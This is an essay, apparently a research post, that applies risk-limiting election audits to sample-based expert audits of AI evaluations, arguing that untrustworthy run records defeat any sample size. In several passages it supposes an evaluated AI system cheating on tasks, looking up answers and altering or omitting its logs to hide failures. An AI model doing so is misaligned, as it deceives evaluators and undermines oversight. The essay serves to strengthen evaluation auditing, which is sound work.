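# Trustworthy records as a precondition for auditing AI evaluations

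## How experts audit an AI evaluation by sampling

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system, called the evaluated system, can do or how it behaves. Evaluators give the system a series of tasks, keep a run record of its inputs and of what it said and did each time, and judge it by those records. A large evaluation consists of thousands of small verdicts, or sub-judgments. People cannot read that much material, so AI models make most of the sub-judgments and human experts check a sample.

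Election officials need to give the losing side a reason to believe a machine count of millions of paper ballots without recounting them all by hand. Statisticians have given them the risk-limiting audit, which checks a sample of ballots and limits the chance that a wrong result stands. It depends on ballots that are genuine, complete and unaltered. The run records of an AI evaluation lack that assurance, because the software that runs the evaluated system usually writes them. Anyone who wants to use the election method for AI therefore has to ask, before turning to the statistics, what would make those records as trustworthy as well-kept ballots.

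### Evaluations built from small judgments

The idea of judging complex work in pieces is older than today's AI agents. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results a person cannot assess unaided. A person trains a simple AI agent by giving feedback on its results. That agent then helps the person judge a more capable agent on a harder task, and the process repeats with harder tasks. In one of their examples, an agent writes a fantasy novel. Reading and assessing whole novels would take the user far too long, so assistant agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose, and the user combines their reports into one evaluation. The user does a smaller share of the work at each level. Leike and colleagues left open whether errors at lower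 levels grow or shrink at higher ones.

In debate, a related proposal, two AI systems argue over an answer before a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version in which one system splits its claim into a few subclaims, its opponent assigns each a probability of being true, and the first system picks one subclaim to split further. The human judges the evidence only at the last step. With two subclaims at each split and thirteen levels, the full argument can rest on as many as 8,192 pieces of evidence, but the debate follows a single path to the bottom level.

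Evaluators already use trees like this. In *PaperBench*, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents could replicate 20 machine-learning papers. They worked with the papers' authors to break the work into 8,316 requirements, each of which an attempt passes or fails. They kept splitting requirements until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check each one in under 15 minutes. The score at each higher level of the tree is a weighted average of the scores directly below it. At 15 minutes per requirement, grading one attempt at every paper would still take about 2,080 hours, so they had a model do the grading, for about $66 an attempt. Its F1 score against human experts was 0.83. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a judge passes bad work or fails good work.

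Newer evaluations use the same arrangement. *RECLAIM* (2026), which also tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, used a model to grade every run because it could work through hundreds of logs and tool calls in minutes. Three people split the same 396 runs between them and graded them without seeing the model's scores. Measured against their grades, the model's had an F1 of 0.82. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used models to search the transcripts of its own evaluations for cheating because it wasn't feasible for people to review every one.

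An F1 of 0.82 leaves room for many wrong verdicts. Whether they matter depends on how many there are and how close the overall result is to the threshold that matters to someone using it. Auditors can settle this by having experts check a random sample. Experts could instead review the cases that look most promising or most suspicious. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026), for instance, describes a trained filter that decides which AI-generated solutions reach the experts. This may well make better use of experts' time, but it doesn't estimate how many errors remain among the cases nobody reviewed.

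### The risk-limiting audit

A risk-limiting audit checks randomly drawn records and has a known minimum chance of correcting a reported result if that result is wrong. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit lets a wrong result stand. With a 5% limit, Appel and Stark explain in *Evidence-Based Elections*, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting a wrong result and never overturns a right one. Stark, a statistician, published the first method of this kind in 2008. In an election, auditors examine randomly drawn ballots until they have strong evidence that a full hand count would confirm the reported winner. If they never find it, they count every ballot by hand, and that count replaces the reported result.

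The 5% means that, of all the wrong results officials might put through the procedure, at most one in twenty would survive. It does not mean that a result which passes is 95% likely to be right. Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017), in *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, point out that a trivial procedure meets this definition: an official could roll a twenty-sided die and do a full hand count unless it came up one. The challenge is to do far less work than that when the reported result is right, and the usual way is to treat the audit as a statistical test. The auditors start from the hypothesis that the result is wrong, and the sample has to refute it. The guarantee covers only who won, so the exact tally may be off by any amount that doesn't change the winner.

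Colorado has run such audits since 2017. CPR News' *Colorado’s ballot counting machines tallied votes securely and accurately, post-election audit finds* (2022) reports that the state's risk limit was about 3% and that counties that found too many discrepancies had to pull more ballots. No audit there had yet led to a full recount, which is the last resort.

### Comparing a human reading with the machine's

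The most efficient version is the comparison audit. The voting machine stores its reading of each ballot, called a cast-vote record, so that auditors can find the matching paper ballot. Auditors first confirm that the cast-vote records add up to the reported result. Then they draw ballots at random, read each one themselves, and compare their reading with the machine's.

Appel and Stark give the example of the 2018 primary for governor of California, in which the top two candidates went on to the general election. Cox beat Villaraigosa for second place by 618,215 votes out of 7,060,646 ballots, a margin of 8.75%. For a 5% risk limit, one method needs a sample of roughly 7 divided by the margin, or about 80 ballots from the whole state, if the audit finds no errors. They estimate that each ballot would take about two minutes, for a total of under three hours.

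A random sample of 80 ballots can check a count of seven million because an error large enough to change the winner would affect many ballots. Misreading one ballot can shift the gap by at most two votes, by taking a vote from Villaraigosa and giving it to Cox. To invent Cox's lead, the machines must therefore have misread at least 309,108 ballots, or 4.4% of the total. Each random draw would then have a 4.4% chance of finding a misread ballot, and the probability that 67 draws in a row would all miss is just under 5%. Appel and Stark's rule is a little more cautious and gives 80. The size of the electorate affects the sample size only through the percentage. Texas began its first statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, and Houston Public Media's *Texas Secretary of State launches first-of-its-kind audit of U.S. Senate election* (2026) gives the margin as nearly 1.2 million in about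 10 million ballots. Appel and Stark's rule would need about 58 ballots for that race.

Auditors have to read more ballots when they have no cast-vote records. In a ballot-polling audit, they ignore how the machine read each ballot and check only whether the reported winner leads in the sample. California would have needed an expected 443 ballots for this kind of audit. The gap between polling and comparison audits widens in close races, because halving the margin doubles a comparison sample but roughly quadruples a polling sample. Comparing whole batches takes even more work. With 500 ballots to a batch, auditors have to read about 500 times as many ballots as when they compare single ones.

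In an AI evaluation, the judge model's verdict corresponds to the cast-vote record, and the run record corresponds to the ballot. The expert reads the run record and reaches their own verdict. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents a platform for analysing brain-imaging data, reports a similar check. Reviewers drew a random fifth of the model judges' verdicts, 272 in all, and confirmed 261 of them. The other 11 differed by one step of severity, and the judges had tended to be too strict. To turn this 96% agreement rate into a risk limit, the reviewers would also need a claim about the overall result and a rule for what to do when they find discrepancies.

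Some evaluators have a second model re-read the sample. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) used one model judge to give all 1,850 grades and another to re-grade 207 of the runs. The second judge was more lenient by an average of 0.16 rubric points. Both judges worked from the same automated analysis of the agents' code, so any mistake in that analysis carried into both sets of grades. Two models may also have much in common, unlike a ballot scanner and the human auditors who re-read the ballots. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) expect shared weights and training data to make AI errors more correlated than human ones.

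*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) offers a guarantee about the judge rather than about an evaluation's result. Its method uses human-labelled examples to set an uncertainty threshold above which the judge declines to give a verdict. This keeps the error rate among the remaining verdicts below a chosen level with high confidence. A risk limit instead caps the chance that a wrong conclusion from one particular evaluation survives the audit.

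### An example with 10,000 sub-judgments

Suppose an evaluation consists of 10,000 sub-judgments of equal weight. The judge model labels 9,400 as acceptable and 600 as unacceptable. Based on this, the developers claim that at least 9,000 are acceptable.

The claim is false only if the judge wrongly accepted at least 401 items. If it wrongly accepted 400, exactly 9,000 of the accepted items are still good. Wrongly rejecting good items cannot make the claim false, since every good item among the 600 rejected ones raises the true number of good items.

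Now experts draw sub-judgments at random from all 10,000, putting each one back so that it can come up again, and compare their own verdict with the judge's. If the claim is false, each draw has at least a 401 in 10,000 chance, or 4.01%, of exposing a wrong acceptance. The chance that 74 draws all miss is at most

(1 − 0.0401)^74 = 0.048,

which is below 0.05. With 73 draws it would be 0.0504, just too high. So the experts can adopt a simple rule: if 74 random draws turn up no wrong acceptance, the claim stands, and otherwise they check all 10,000. That rule has a risk limit of 5%. At a quarter of an hour per sub-judgment, the sample takes 18.5 hours and the full check 2,500.

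The sample size depends heavily on how many wrong acceptances it would take to make the claim false. If the developers had claimed 9,300, 101 would be enough, and the experts would need 296 draws with no wrong acceptances.

The rule is also rather harsh on true claims. If the judge wrongly accepted 100 items, the claim is comfortably true, yet 74 draws contain no errors only 48% of the time. In the other cases, the experts face an unnecessary full check. They could decide beforehand to draw 117 and tolerate one wrong acceptance, which keeps the 5% limit and clears this particular claim about two times in three. They cannot start with 74, find an error, and only then extend the sample to 117 and tolerate that error, because the second chance to pass raises the risk of clearing a false claim to 7.4%. Auditors who want to look at the results as they come in can use sequential statistical methods.

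None of this requires an assumption about why the judge errs. Random draws are just as likely to find its mistakes if they all occur in one type of task or all stem from one misunderstanding. This is an advantage, since Bowkis and colleagues think it is hard to combine pieces of evidence whose errors are correlated. But it holds because the claim is about the number of errors. If the overall result needed every one of the 10,000 sub-judgments to be right, a single error would overturn it, and 74 draws would find that error less than 1% of the time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues face the same difficulty in debate, where a dishonest debater can hide one false step among many that nobody can tell apart. Their protocol accepts only arguments that small changes in the subclaims' probabilities cannot easily overturn, much as a few miscounted ballots cannot overturn an election with a wide margin.

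The arithmetic also depends on the experts' verdicts being correct. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically flawed for some tasks in AI safety research, and that splitting these tasks into smaller ones may not fix the problem. If they are right, an audit of such tasks shows only that the judge agrees with the experts.

The audit also depends on trustworthy records, because Bernhard and colleagues define a "correct" outcome as "what a full manual tally of the paper trail would show". In elections this is less worrying than it sounds, because voters can read a paper ballot before they cast it and a separate compliance audit checks how officials have kept the ballots since. In the example, the developers' claim is wrong only if experts who checked all 10,000 sub-judgments against the run records would find fewer than 9,000 acceptable. The 5% applies only to that case.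 Suppose the evaluated system cheated on 500 of the accepted tasks and the run records leave the cheating out. An expert who draws one of those tasks will agree with the judge, and so would experts who read every record, so the claim is correct by the audit's definition.

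## Why a larger sample cannot make up for untrustworthy records

Sampling more records would not expose the cheating on those 500 tasks, because no record mentions it. Any audit by sample has this weakness, because auditors check claims against the records and so cannot detect what the records omit.

### What the guarantee is about

Auditors compare a reported result with an audit trail, the whole body of records behind it, to test whether people and machines read and added up those records correctly. In *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended*, Rivest (2018) excludes custody of the ballots from this test and assigns it to a compliance audit. One of his numbered assumptions is that the paper votes are the truth about a contest.

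A 5% risk limit therefore applies only to whether the reported result matches what a full check of the records would show. To conclude anything about how people voted, or about what an AI system did, an auditor must also assume that a full check of the records would show what happened. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, acknowledge in a footnote that a full hand count shows how people voted if the trail is accurate and complete and nobody miscounts. If the assumption is false, the 5% figure may still be correct about the records, but it doesn't apply to what happened.

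Sampling can't establish that the records are trustworthy, because every sample comes from those same records. Bernhard and colleagues warn that an audit generally cannot detect an unreliable trail of records. The standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) for American financial auditors similarly distinguish sampling risk from other risks. *AS 2315* defines sampling risk as the chance that a sample leads the auditor to a different conclusion than checking every item would. This risk shrinks as the sample grows. All other risk is nonsampling risk, and an auditor can examine every transaction and still miss a misstatement. Under *AS 1105*, more evidence of the same type cannot compensate for its poor quality.

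*SOBA* (Benaloh, Jones and colleagues, 2011) describes two American elections from 2006 that show the difference. In Pottawattamie County, Iowa, misconfigured scanners miscounted absentee ballots in every contest and changed two outcomes. The county auditor ordered a hand recount, which corrected both. In Sarasota County, Florida, electronic voting machines recorded no vote for the US House for about 15% of voters, far more than could plausibly have skipped the race on purpose. The missing votes probably decided the contest. The machines had kept too little evidence for anyone to establish the cause or what those voters had wanted, and reading every electronic record in the county would have turned up the same blanks.

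Researchers who design election audits state openly that the records must be trustworthy. *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) assumes, among other things, that the ballots show what voters intended and that nobody could alter them afterwards, and it leaves both assumptions to be verified by other means. *MERGE* (Adida, Caron and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the statistical procedure, which takes in sampled ballots and accepts or rejects a result, from a valid risk-limiting audit. Officials can follow the procedure perfectly and still fail to limit the risk if the ballots misstate what voters wanted or were not stored securely.

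Appel and Stark add that auditing a bad trail can replace a right result with a wrong one. An audit is guaranteed not to overturn a right result only if the records are sound. In the evaluation with 10,000 sub-judgments, the judge accepted 9,400 and the developers claim that at least 9,000 are acceptable. Suppose the judge wrongly accepted only 100 and was right about all 600 rejections, so that 9,300 are acceptable and the claim is true. After the judge has finished, a storage fault cuts off the ends of 500 logs from good runs. Experts reading the shortened logs would fail those runs, so there now appear to be 600 wrong acceptances, and 74 draws have a 99% chance of including at least one. When the experts find one, they check everything, count 8,800 acceptable items and reject a true claim. A larger sample would make this even more likely.

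### Altered records in the example

Now suppose the alterations hide failures instead. The developers' claim is false only if the judge wrongly accepted at least 401 items. If *k* of the 401 have records that someone has altered to look right, experts who draw those items will agree with the judge, and only 401 − *k* wrong acceptances are left for them to find. For a 5% risk limit, they need *n* draws without an error, where *n* is the smallest number that satisfies

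(1 − (401 − *k*)/10,000)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

| Altered records (*k*) | Wrong acceptances left to find | Error-free draws for a 5% limit | Chance that 74 draws find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 401 | 74 | 4.8% |
| 200 | 201 | 148 | 22% |
| 300 | 101 | 296 | 47% |
| 400 | 1 | 29,956 | 99% |
| 401 | 0 | no number is enough | 100% |

With up to about 300 alterations, the experts can make up for the damage by drawing more items. At 15 minutes each, 296 draws take 74 hours. With 400 alterations, only one visible error remains, and finding it by random draws with replacement takes almost three times as many draws as there are items, so the experts would do better to read all 10,000 once. With 401, no visible error remains, so even reading every item fails. Similarly, Benaloh and colleagues conclude that if an election's ballots fail their compliance audit, even a full hand count gives no assurance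 of how people voted.

These figures apply when auditors know that at most *k* records are false and plan for it by treating all *k* as hidden wrong acceptances. If they check everything, they can let the claim stand only if they find no more than 400 − *k* visible wrong acceptances.

Auditors who keep to the original rule are much worse off. Say the judge wrongly accepted exactly 401 items and someone has altered one of their records. If the sample is free of errors, the claim stands. If it contains an error, the experts check all 10,000 items, find 400 wrong acceptances and count exactly 9,000 acceptable items, so the claim still stands. One false record has raised the risk of approving a false claim from 5% to 100%. A claim that is further from the truth takes more alterations to protect. With 600 wrong acceptances, someone would have to hide 200 of them for a full check to come out in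 the developers' favour.

### Adding the chance of corruption

Auditors might be unable to limit the number of altered records but willing to state a probability that the records are corrupt. Suppose that, when a claim is false, there is a 2% chance that the records are corrupt enough to hide this from a full check and that nobody has noticed the corruption. The false claim can then pass the audit because of the corrupt records, with a probability of 2%, or because the records are good enough but the sample misses the errors, with a probability of at most 5%. The total risk cannot exceed the sum of the two, so it is at most 7%.

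A larger sample lowers only the 5% risk limit. With 113 error-free draws instead of 74, the risk limit falls to 1% and the total to 3%. With 169, the total falls to 2.1%. Appel and Stark treat a full hand count as an audit with a risk limit of zero, but even that would leave the 2% risk from untrustworthy records.

The 2% also has to be the rate of corrupt records among false claims, which could be far higher than the rate among all evaluations. Imagine 1,000 evaluations, of which 100 make a false claim and 20 have corrupt records. If corruption is unrelated to the results, about two of the false claims rest on corrupt records. But if systems alter their records to hide failures, all 20 evaluations with corrupt records could be among the 100 that make false claims. The relevant probability would then be 20%, and the total risk up to 25%.

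Evaluators rarely know this probability. As Benaloh and colleagues point out, the 5% comes from the random draw of the sample and needs no assumption that votes or voters are random, but no random draw determines which records are corrupt. Stark (2022), in *Pay No Attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, reviews the usual ways of giving a probability a meaning, and none fits well here. Corruption has no symmetry, like that of a die, that would make its outcomes equally likely. A frequency requires repeated trials. Evaluators could estimate one for accidental faults by comparing many records with an independent account, but the count would miss deliberate alterations that nobody notices, and a new model may not behave like the last one.

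The remaining option is degrees of belief, which Stark thinks may work for someone deciding how to bet their own money, but they describe the person who holds them. A sceptic who distrusts the developers has no reason to adopt the developers' belief about their own records. Stark uses the word "quantifauxcation" for assigning a meaningless number and then trusting the result because it is a number. The 7% would be an example if an evaluator chose the 2% because it felt about right.

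### Alterations near the top

The example so far gives every sub-judgment the same weight. In an evaluation built as a tree, a verdict near the top stands for many below it, so fewer alterations can change the result. Hall and colleagues describe the same effect in elections that officials audit by the batch, where a few wrong batches can make the outcome wrong if each batch can hold a large error.

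Suppose the 10,000 items are divided into ten branches of 1,000. A model reads the verdicts in each branch and gives the branch a score, and the overall result is the average of the ten scores. If the model scored one branch at 45% and someone changes the record to 95%, the overall result rises by five percentage points. Someone altering verdicts on individual items would have to change 500 of them to get the same rise. In the recursive reward modelling of Leike and colleagues, an early verdict can have similarly wide effects, because human feedback trains the agents that later help people judge harder tasks.

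Auditors have methods for ordinary errors of this size. Under *AS 2315*, they should consider examining every item that could by itself exceed the tolerable error, instead of sampling. Hall and colleagues describe another method, common in financial auditing, in which auditors draw each item with a probability proportional to the error it could hold. With ten branch scores, experts can examine all of them. But examining a score doesn't help if its record is false and convincing. The experts would have to work out the score again from the verdicts below it, which they can do only if those records are intact. High-level records therefore deserve the most protection per record, but nobody can check them without the lower ones.

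The level at which a false record sits matters much less when a branch passes only if every item in it passes. A single false record at the bottom can then hide the one failure that should have made the branch fail.

### Whether altered records would look odd

Experts may not notice that a record has been altered. Their job in an audit is to decide whether the work was acceptable, and they may have no reason to suspect a record that reads smoothly. They might notice a careless forger's mistakes, such as a timestamp out of order or an answer to a question that nobody asked.

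Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found that one of the best model readers flagged 49% of carefully altered records and 5% of unaltered ones. Finding one altered record would be enough to raise the alarm, but the false flags make real alterations hard to identify. In 74 random draws from an honest evaluation, such a reader would flag about four records. If 401 of the 10,000 records were altered, it would flag about five. Investigators couldn't tell the two cases apart by counting flags, so they would need evidence from outside the records to check each flagged record.

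In financial auditing, *AS 1105* also puts more weight on the source of evidence than on the auditor's ability to spot a false document. It treats evidence from a knowledgeable party independent of the company as generally more reliable than evidence from inside it. It does not expect auditors to be experts in authenticating documents, although they have to investigate if they see signs that one is false.

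### What an audit of doubtful records is worth

A flawed audit trail can still provide some evidence. For Benaloh and colleagues, an election fails its compliance audit when officials lack strong evidence that they followed the procedures. Failing doesn't require evidence that they broke them, so the records may still be accurate.

The strength of the evidence from an error-free sample depends on the chance that the records are corrupted. Suppose that if a claim is true, the judge wrongly accepted nothing, so 74 draws would always be error-free. With sound records, a false claim would produce 74 error-free draws at most 4.8% of the time, so the sample is at least 20 times as likely if the claim is true. Now suppose that one false claim in five comes with records that hide the failures completely. The sample is then only about four times as likely if the claim is true, and further draws cannot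 raise that ratio above five. The sample is still some evidence, but the limit on its strength depends on how often false claims come with corrupted records, which evaluators seldom know.

Finding errors in untrustworthy records can be much more informative than finding none. If the only plausible alterations make the evaluated system look better, the visible failures are probably real and the true number is at least as high. Experts who find 600 wrong acceptances in such records have good grounds to reject the claim.

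*Limiting Risk by Turning Manifest Phantoms into Evil Zombies* (2012) calls a risk-limiting audit "mere theater" when there is no strong evidence that the trail is accurate enough. That is fair if officials present the audit as proof of who won. But Appel and Stark allow that, at best, such an audit can check whether counting errors changed the outcome that the trail shows. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent audit checks the judge model. If experts find no wrong acceptance in 74 draws, they have tested, at a 5% risk limit, whether the judge misread so many records that the claim would be false even if the records were accurate. That test is useful when the judge's F1 score is 0.82. The developers could then report strong evidence that experts who read all 10,000 records would find at least 9,000 acceptable, but they would need other evidence to say that the system did acceptable work on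 9,000 tasks.

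## What could take the place of the voter-verified ballot

In an election, that other evidence comes from the voters. A voter who fills in an oval with a pen knows which candidate they want and records the choice by hand, without software. The marks therefore necessarily reflect what the voter did, as Appel and Stark point out. They are also usually easy to read. In Minnesota's 2008 US Senate race, the state canvassing board found only about one in 10,000 of the 2.4 million votes too ambiguous to interpret.

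A paperless touchscreen machine breaks this connection. The voter touches a name, and the machine's software adds a vote to a counter in its memory. When the polls close, the machine prints its totals, but that paper shows only what the software reports. Officials can use it to check that they added up the precincts correctly, but not whether the machine counted the votes correctly.

Even a hand-marked ballot doesn't record what a voter wanted. In *Ballot-Marking Devices (BMDs) Cannot Assure the Will of the Voters*, Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) note that nobody else can observe a voter's intention, because it is a psychological state. They require only that a voting system record the vote the voter expressed by marking paper or touching a screen.

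No one in an AI evaluation checks the record the way a voter checks a ballot. Election researchers have defined what that check adds to the evidence and measured how often voters fail to make it, and any substitute would have to add the same thing.

### Detecting a fault and proving it

*On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) proposed that officials prefer software-independent voting systems, in which an undetected error or change in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in an election's outcome. The software may still fail, but a failure that changes the outcome must leave some trace outside the software.

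In the final version, which has the same title, Rivest (2008) explains the idea with a thought experiment about an adversary who can secretly replace any software in the voting system. If the adversary could then change the outcome without risk of detection, the system depends on its software. Rivest argues that inspecting the code doesn't solve the problem, because finding every error in a large program is effectively impossible. His maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system". Hand-marked ballots counted by a scanner pass the test, because a hand count would expose a wrong count by the scanner. They also meet a stronger condition, that officials can correct the error without rerunning the election.

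The principle of software independence entered the US federal guidelines for voting systems in 2021. Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues found gaps when they tried to state it mathematically in *A Declaration of Software Independence* (2023). Read literally, the principle allows a system that rejects every reported outcome, because it doesn't penalize false alarms. They also argue that a system is software-independent only with respect to a particular set of audits. If the only check that would expose a fault is too expensive, or the law doesn't provide for it, the fault is undetectable in practice.

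Appel and colleagues object that "undetectable" leaves open who detects the fault and what they can prove. Suppose a voter touches candidate A on a screen and the machine prints candidate B. The voter has detected a fault but cannot prove it, because nobody else saw, or should have seen, where the voter touched the screen. Appel and colleagues therefore propose two stricter conditions. A voting system is contestable if, whenever a software fault makes the outcome wrong, it can produce public evidence that the outcome is untrustworthy. It is defensible if, whenever the reported outcome is right, officials can produce convincing public evidence for it, whatever the software did. Without defensibility, anyone who dislikes a correct result can allege a malfunction and officials cannot refute it. A system that uses hand-marked ballots has both properties if officials keep the ballots secure and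 audit the count.

### Ballots that voters can check but seldom do

A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen computer that prints the voter's choices on paper. The voter takes the printout to a scanner, and the printout becomes the official ballot. The devices help people who cannot mark a paper ballot unaided, and Georgia and South Carolina have adopted them for all voters. If someone has tampered with the software, the device can show the right choices on its screen and print different ones. No audit of the paper would find the error, since the paper itself is wrong. Only voters can find the error, by reading the printout before they cast it.

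Most voters don't check their printouts carefully. Appel and Stark cite a 2018 study of Tennessee voters in which 47% did not look at their printouts. The others looked for an average of 3.9 seconds, on a ballot with 18 contests. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports that when researchers in the same study asked people to review a blank copy of their ballot right after voting, most failed to notice that it had the wrong contests or was missing some.

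In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with 241 people in two libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They modified real voting machines to print one wrong choice on every ballot. Of the 91 people who voted without special prompting, 40% examined the printout and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Appel and Stark have this gap in mind when they call such ballots "voter verifiable" but not "voter verified".

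It might seem that even 7% of voters would be enough to raise the alarm. Bernhard and colleagues worked out how many complaints to expect. Take an election with a million voters and a reported margin of 0.5%, or 5,000 votes. Switching one vote changes the gap by two, so an attacker needs 2,500 false ballots in the count. If 6.6% of voters catch and correct the error, the attacker has to misprint about 2,677 ballots, and only about 177 people complain, fewer than one in 5,000. In general, if the margin is *m* and voters catch a share *d* of the errors, the share of voters who complain is

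*m* × *d* / (2 × (1 − *d*)).

The complaint rate rises steeply when *d* is large, because every correction adds a complaint and forces the attacker to misprint another ballot. But voters would have to catch 80% of the errors before 1% of voters complained. The calculation also assumes that the attacker picks victims at random. An attacker who targeted inattentive voters would draw even fewer complaints. Limiting the use of the devices helps a lot. In Maryland, only 1.8% of voters use them, so an attacker would have to alter so many of their ballots that 1% of these voters would complain even if they caught only 6.7% of the errors.

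Officials would still have to decide what to do about the complaints. A voter who reports a wrong printout may be mistaken or lying. Appel and colleagues point out that if officials voided any election in which one voter in 400 complained, a few dishonest voters could overturn a sound result. An investigation might show that someone had hacked a device, but it could not prove that nobody had, or recover the votes people meant to cast.

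### What prompting can achieve

In 2008, Rivest assumed that enough voters would be observant, and suggested more voter education if they turned out not to be. Several experiments have since tested whether prompting voters helps. The table gives the results from Ann Arbor.

| What voters received | People | Examined the printout | Told a poll worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
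| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A reminder at check-in | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing: told that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing: asked whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and told that the paper is the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list of candidates to vote for, and asked whether they had reviewed each selection | 21 | 95% | 86% |

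The sign and the early reminder did not help. A spoken prompt after printing helped a little, and a list to check against helped much more. The groups were small, though, and only the larger of the two groups with a list improved by a statistically significant amount. Those participants were also following a list the researchers had written, which may have made them more careful than they would be with their own choices.

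Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, measured separately whether people examine their printed ballot and whether those who do can find an error. Among the 108 participants, 44% of those who received prompts examined the printout, compared with 2% of those who did not. Of the 25 people who examined it, 19 found an error. In a later experiment, *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) told all 64 participants to look for differences and let them keep their lists. Participants made four mistakes in 1,440 contests. The design implies that about 220 of those contests were altered, and participants missed three of them. They took nearly four minutes to check a ballot with 40 contests.

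People can verify a record almost perfectly if they know that checking it is their job, have something independent to compare it with, and take the time. Few voters in a real polling place meet all three conditions.

Officials can also test the devices themselves during the election, which doesn't rely on ordinary voters. Wallach (2019), in *On the security of ballot marking devices*, looks for auditing procedures that would give officials confidence in their devices. In the live audits he recommends, as Kortum and colleagues describe them, officials follow a script on randomly chosen devices and compare the printout with it. A mismatch is evidence against the device, because the testers can show what they entered. Software might recognise testers because they get through the script unusually quickly, so the test votes have to imitate the choices and pace of real voters. Appel and colleagues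 think the number of tests needed is prohibitive. They add that even a test that caught a device cheating would not show who had won.

### Run records and summaries of them

In an AI evaluation, the run record takes the place of the ballot, but it is weaker evidence than a hand-marked ballot. It is more like a printout from a ballot-marking device that no voter has looked at, because the harness writes it and nobody who knows what happened confirms it. Rivest's thought experiment leads to the same conclusion. Someone who could secretly replace the harness could make it log a clean run whenever the evaluated system cheated, and experts who read every record would find nothing. An evaluation that has only the harness's own log is therefore software-dependent, though a second record from an independent ledger could change that.

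Experts often see even less than the run record, because the records are so long. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 runs of AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts of more than 10,000 words. Evaluators may therefore be tempted to have a model summarise each run and give experts only the summaries.

Checks on an election can miss errors if they rely on copies of the ballots. In the Australian Senate count, officials scan the paper ballots, and both the automatic and the manual data entry work from the scanned image. According to *Auditing Australian Senate Ballots* (2016), nobody appeared to check that the image matched the paper. A faulty or compromised scanner could therefore alter an image without any later check detecting it. Observers could ask to see the paper, but they would have little reason to if the image was clear and matched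 the recorded preferences. When American postal ballots are too creased to scan, staff copy them by hand onto fresh ballots. Rivest's *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* advises auditors to examine the original rather than the copy.

A model's summary of a run is such a copy. If the summary leaves out that the evaluated system looked up the answer, both the judge and the expert will miss it, and their agreement will not be evidence about the run. The audit trail has to be the original run records, and the experts have to work from them.

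A summary can still save time by showing experts where to look. CAISI's reviewer models return the numbers of the messages that support each finding, so an expert can go straight to them. This helps to confirm quickly that the system cheated, but it is less useful for confirming that it didn't, because nothing directs the expert to passages the reviewer model overlooked. Experts auditing for wrong acceptances must therefore read some material beyond the cited passages.

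### What the record of a sub-judgment must hold

An expert can redo a sub-judgment only with everything that the judge had. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide an agent's log into its inputs, its execution and its outputs, and they want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* lists what its own reviewer models receive. Together they suggest that the record of one sub-judgment needs the following:

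- The exact question, with the rubric and the rules that the evaluated system had to follow. CAISI once forbade systems to look up any additional information about a software vulnerability, and later rewrote the rule to let them download the software's source code. The same run could break the old rule and obey the new one.
- The evidence that the judge saw, word for word, including the responses to tool calls. If software shortened a long log to fit the judge's input, the record should show where. It should also include any reference answer that the judge received.
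- The lower-level answers that the judge relied on, each with an identifier that leads to its own record. Benaloh and colleagues require the same of ballots, which need a serial number or a known position in a batch to match them to their cast-vote records. A hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, can tie an identifier to one exact version of a record.
- The exact version of the judge model, with its settings, instructions and tools. The same model may give a different verdict on a second try, so the ability to run it again is no substitute for a record of what it did the first time.
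- The output, meaning the verdict and any reasons given. CAISI combines the scores of several reviewer models, so its record would need each score as well as the average.
- The actions taken. If the judge ran code or searched files, the expert needs the commands and their results. The same goes for the evaluated system, which may have fixed a bug by understanding it or by copying a later version of the code.

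Evaluators may find it hard to assemble all this. Kirgis and colleagues note that an agent's instructions can come from the benchmark, from the tools and prompts around the model, and from the model's provider, so it takes work to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Basic conditions can also go undocumented. CAISI ran SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, with internet access, and had to read other evaluators' posted transcripts to learn that they had run it without.

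The reference answer helps the judge as the list of candidates helped voters. In CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewer models often mistook legitimate solutions for cheating until they received the intended solutions, which made them significantly more reliable. They also struggled to tell from a transcript whether the system had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the original score too. An expert will probably need the same help. But the score reveals the first grader's conclusion, so it may be better to withhold it until the expert has reached a verdict, unless the expert needs it to answer the question.

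### Why a score needs its logs

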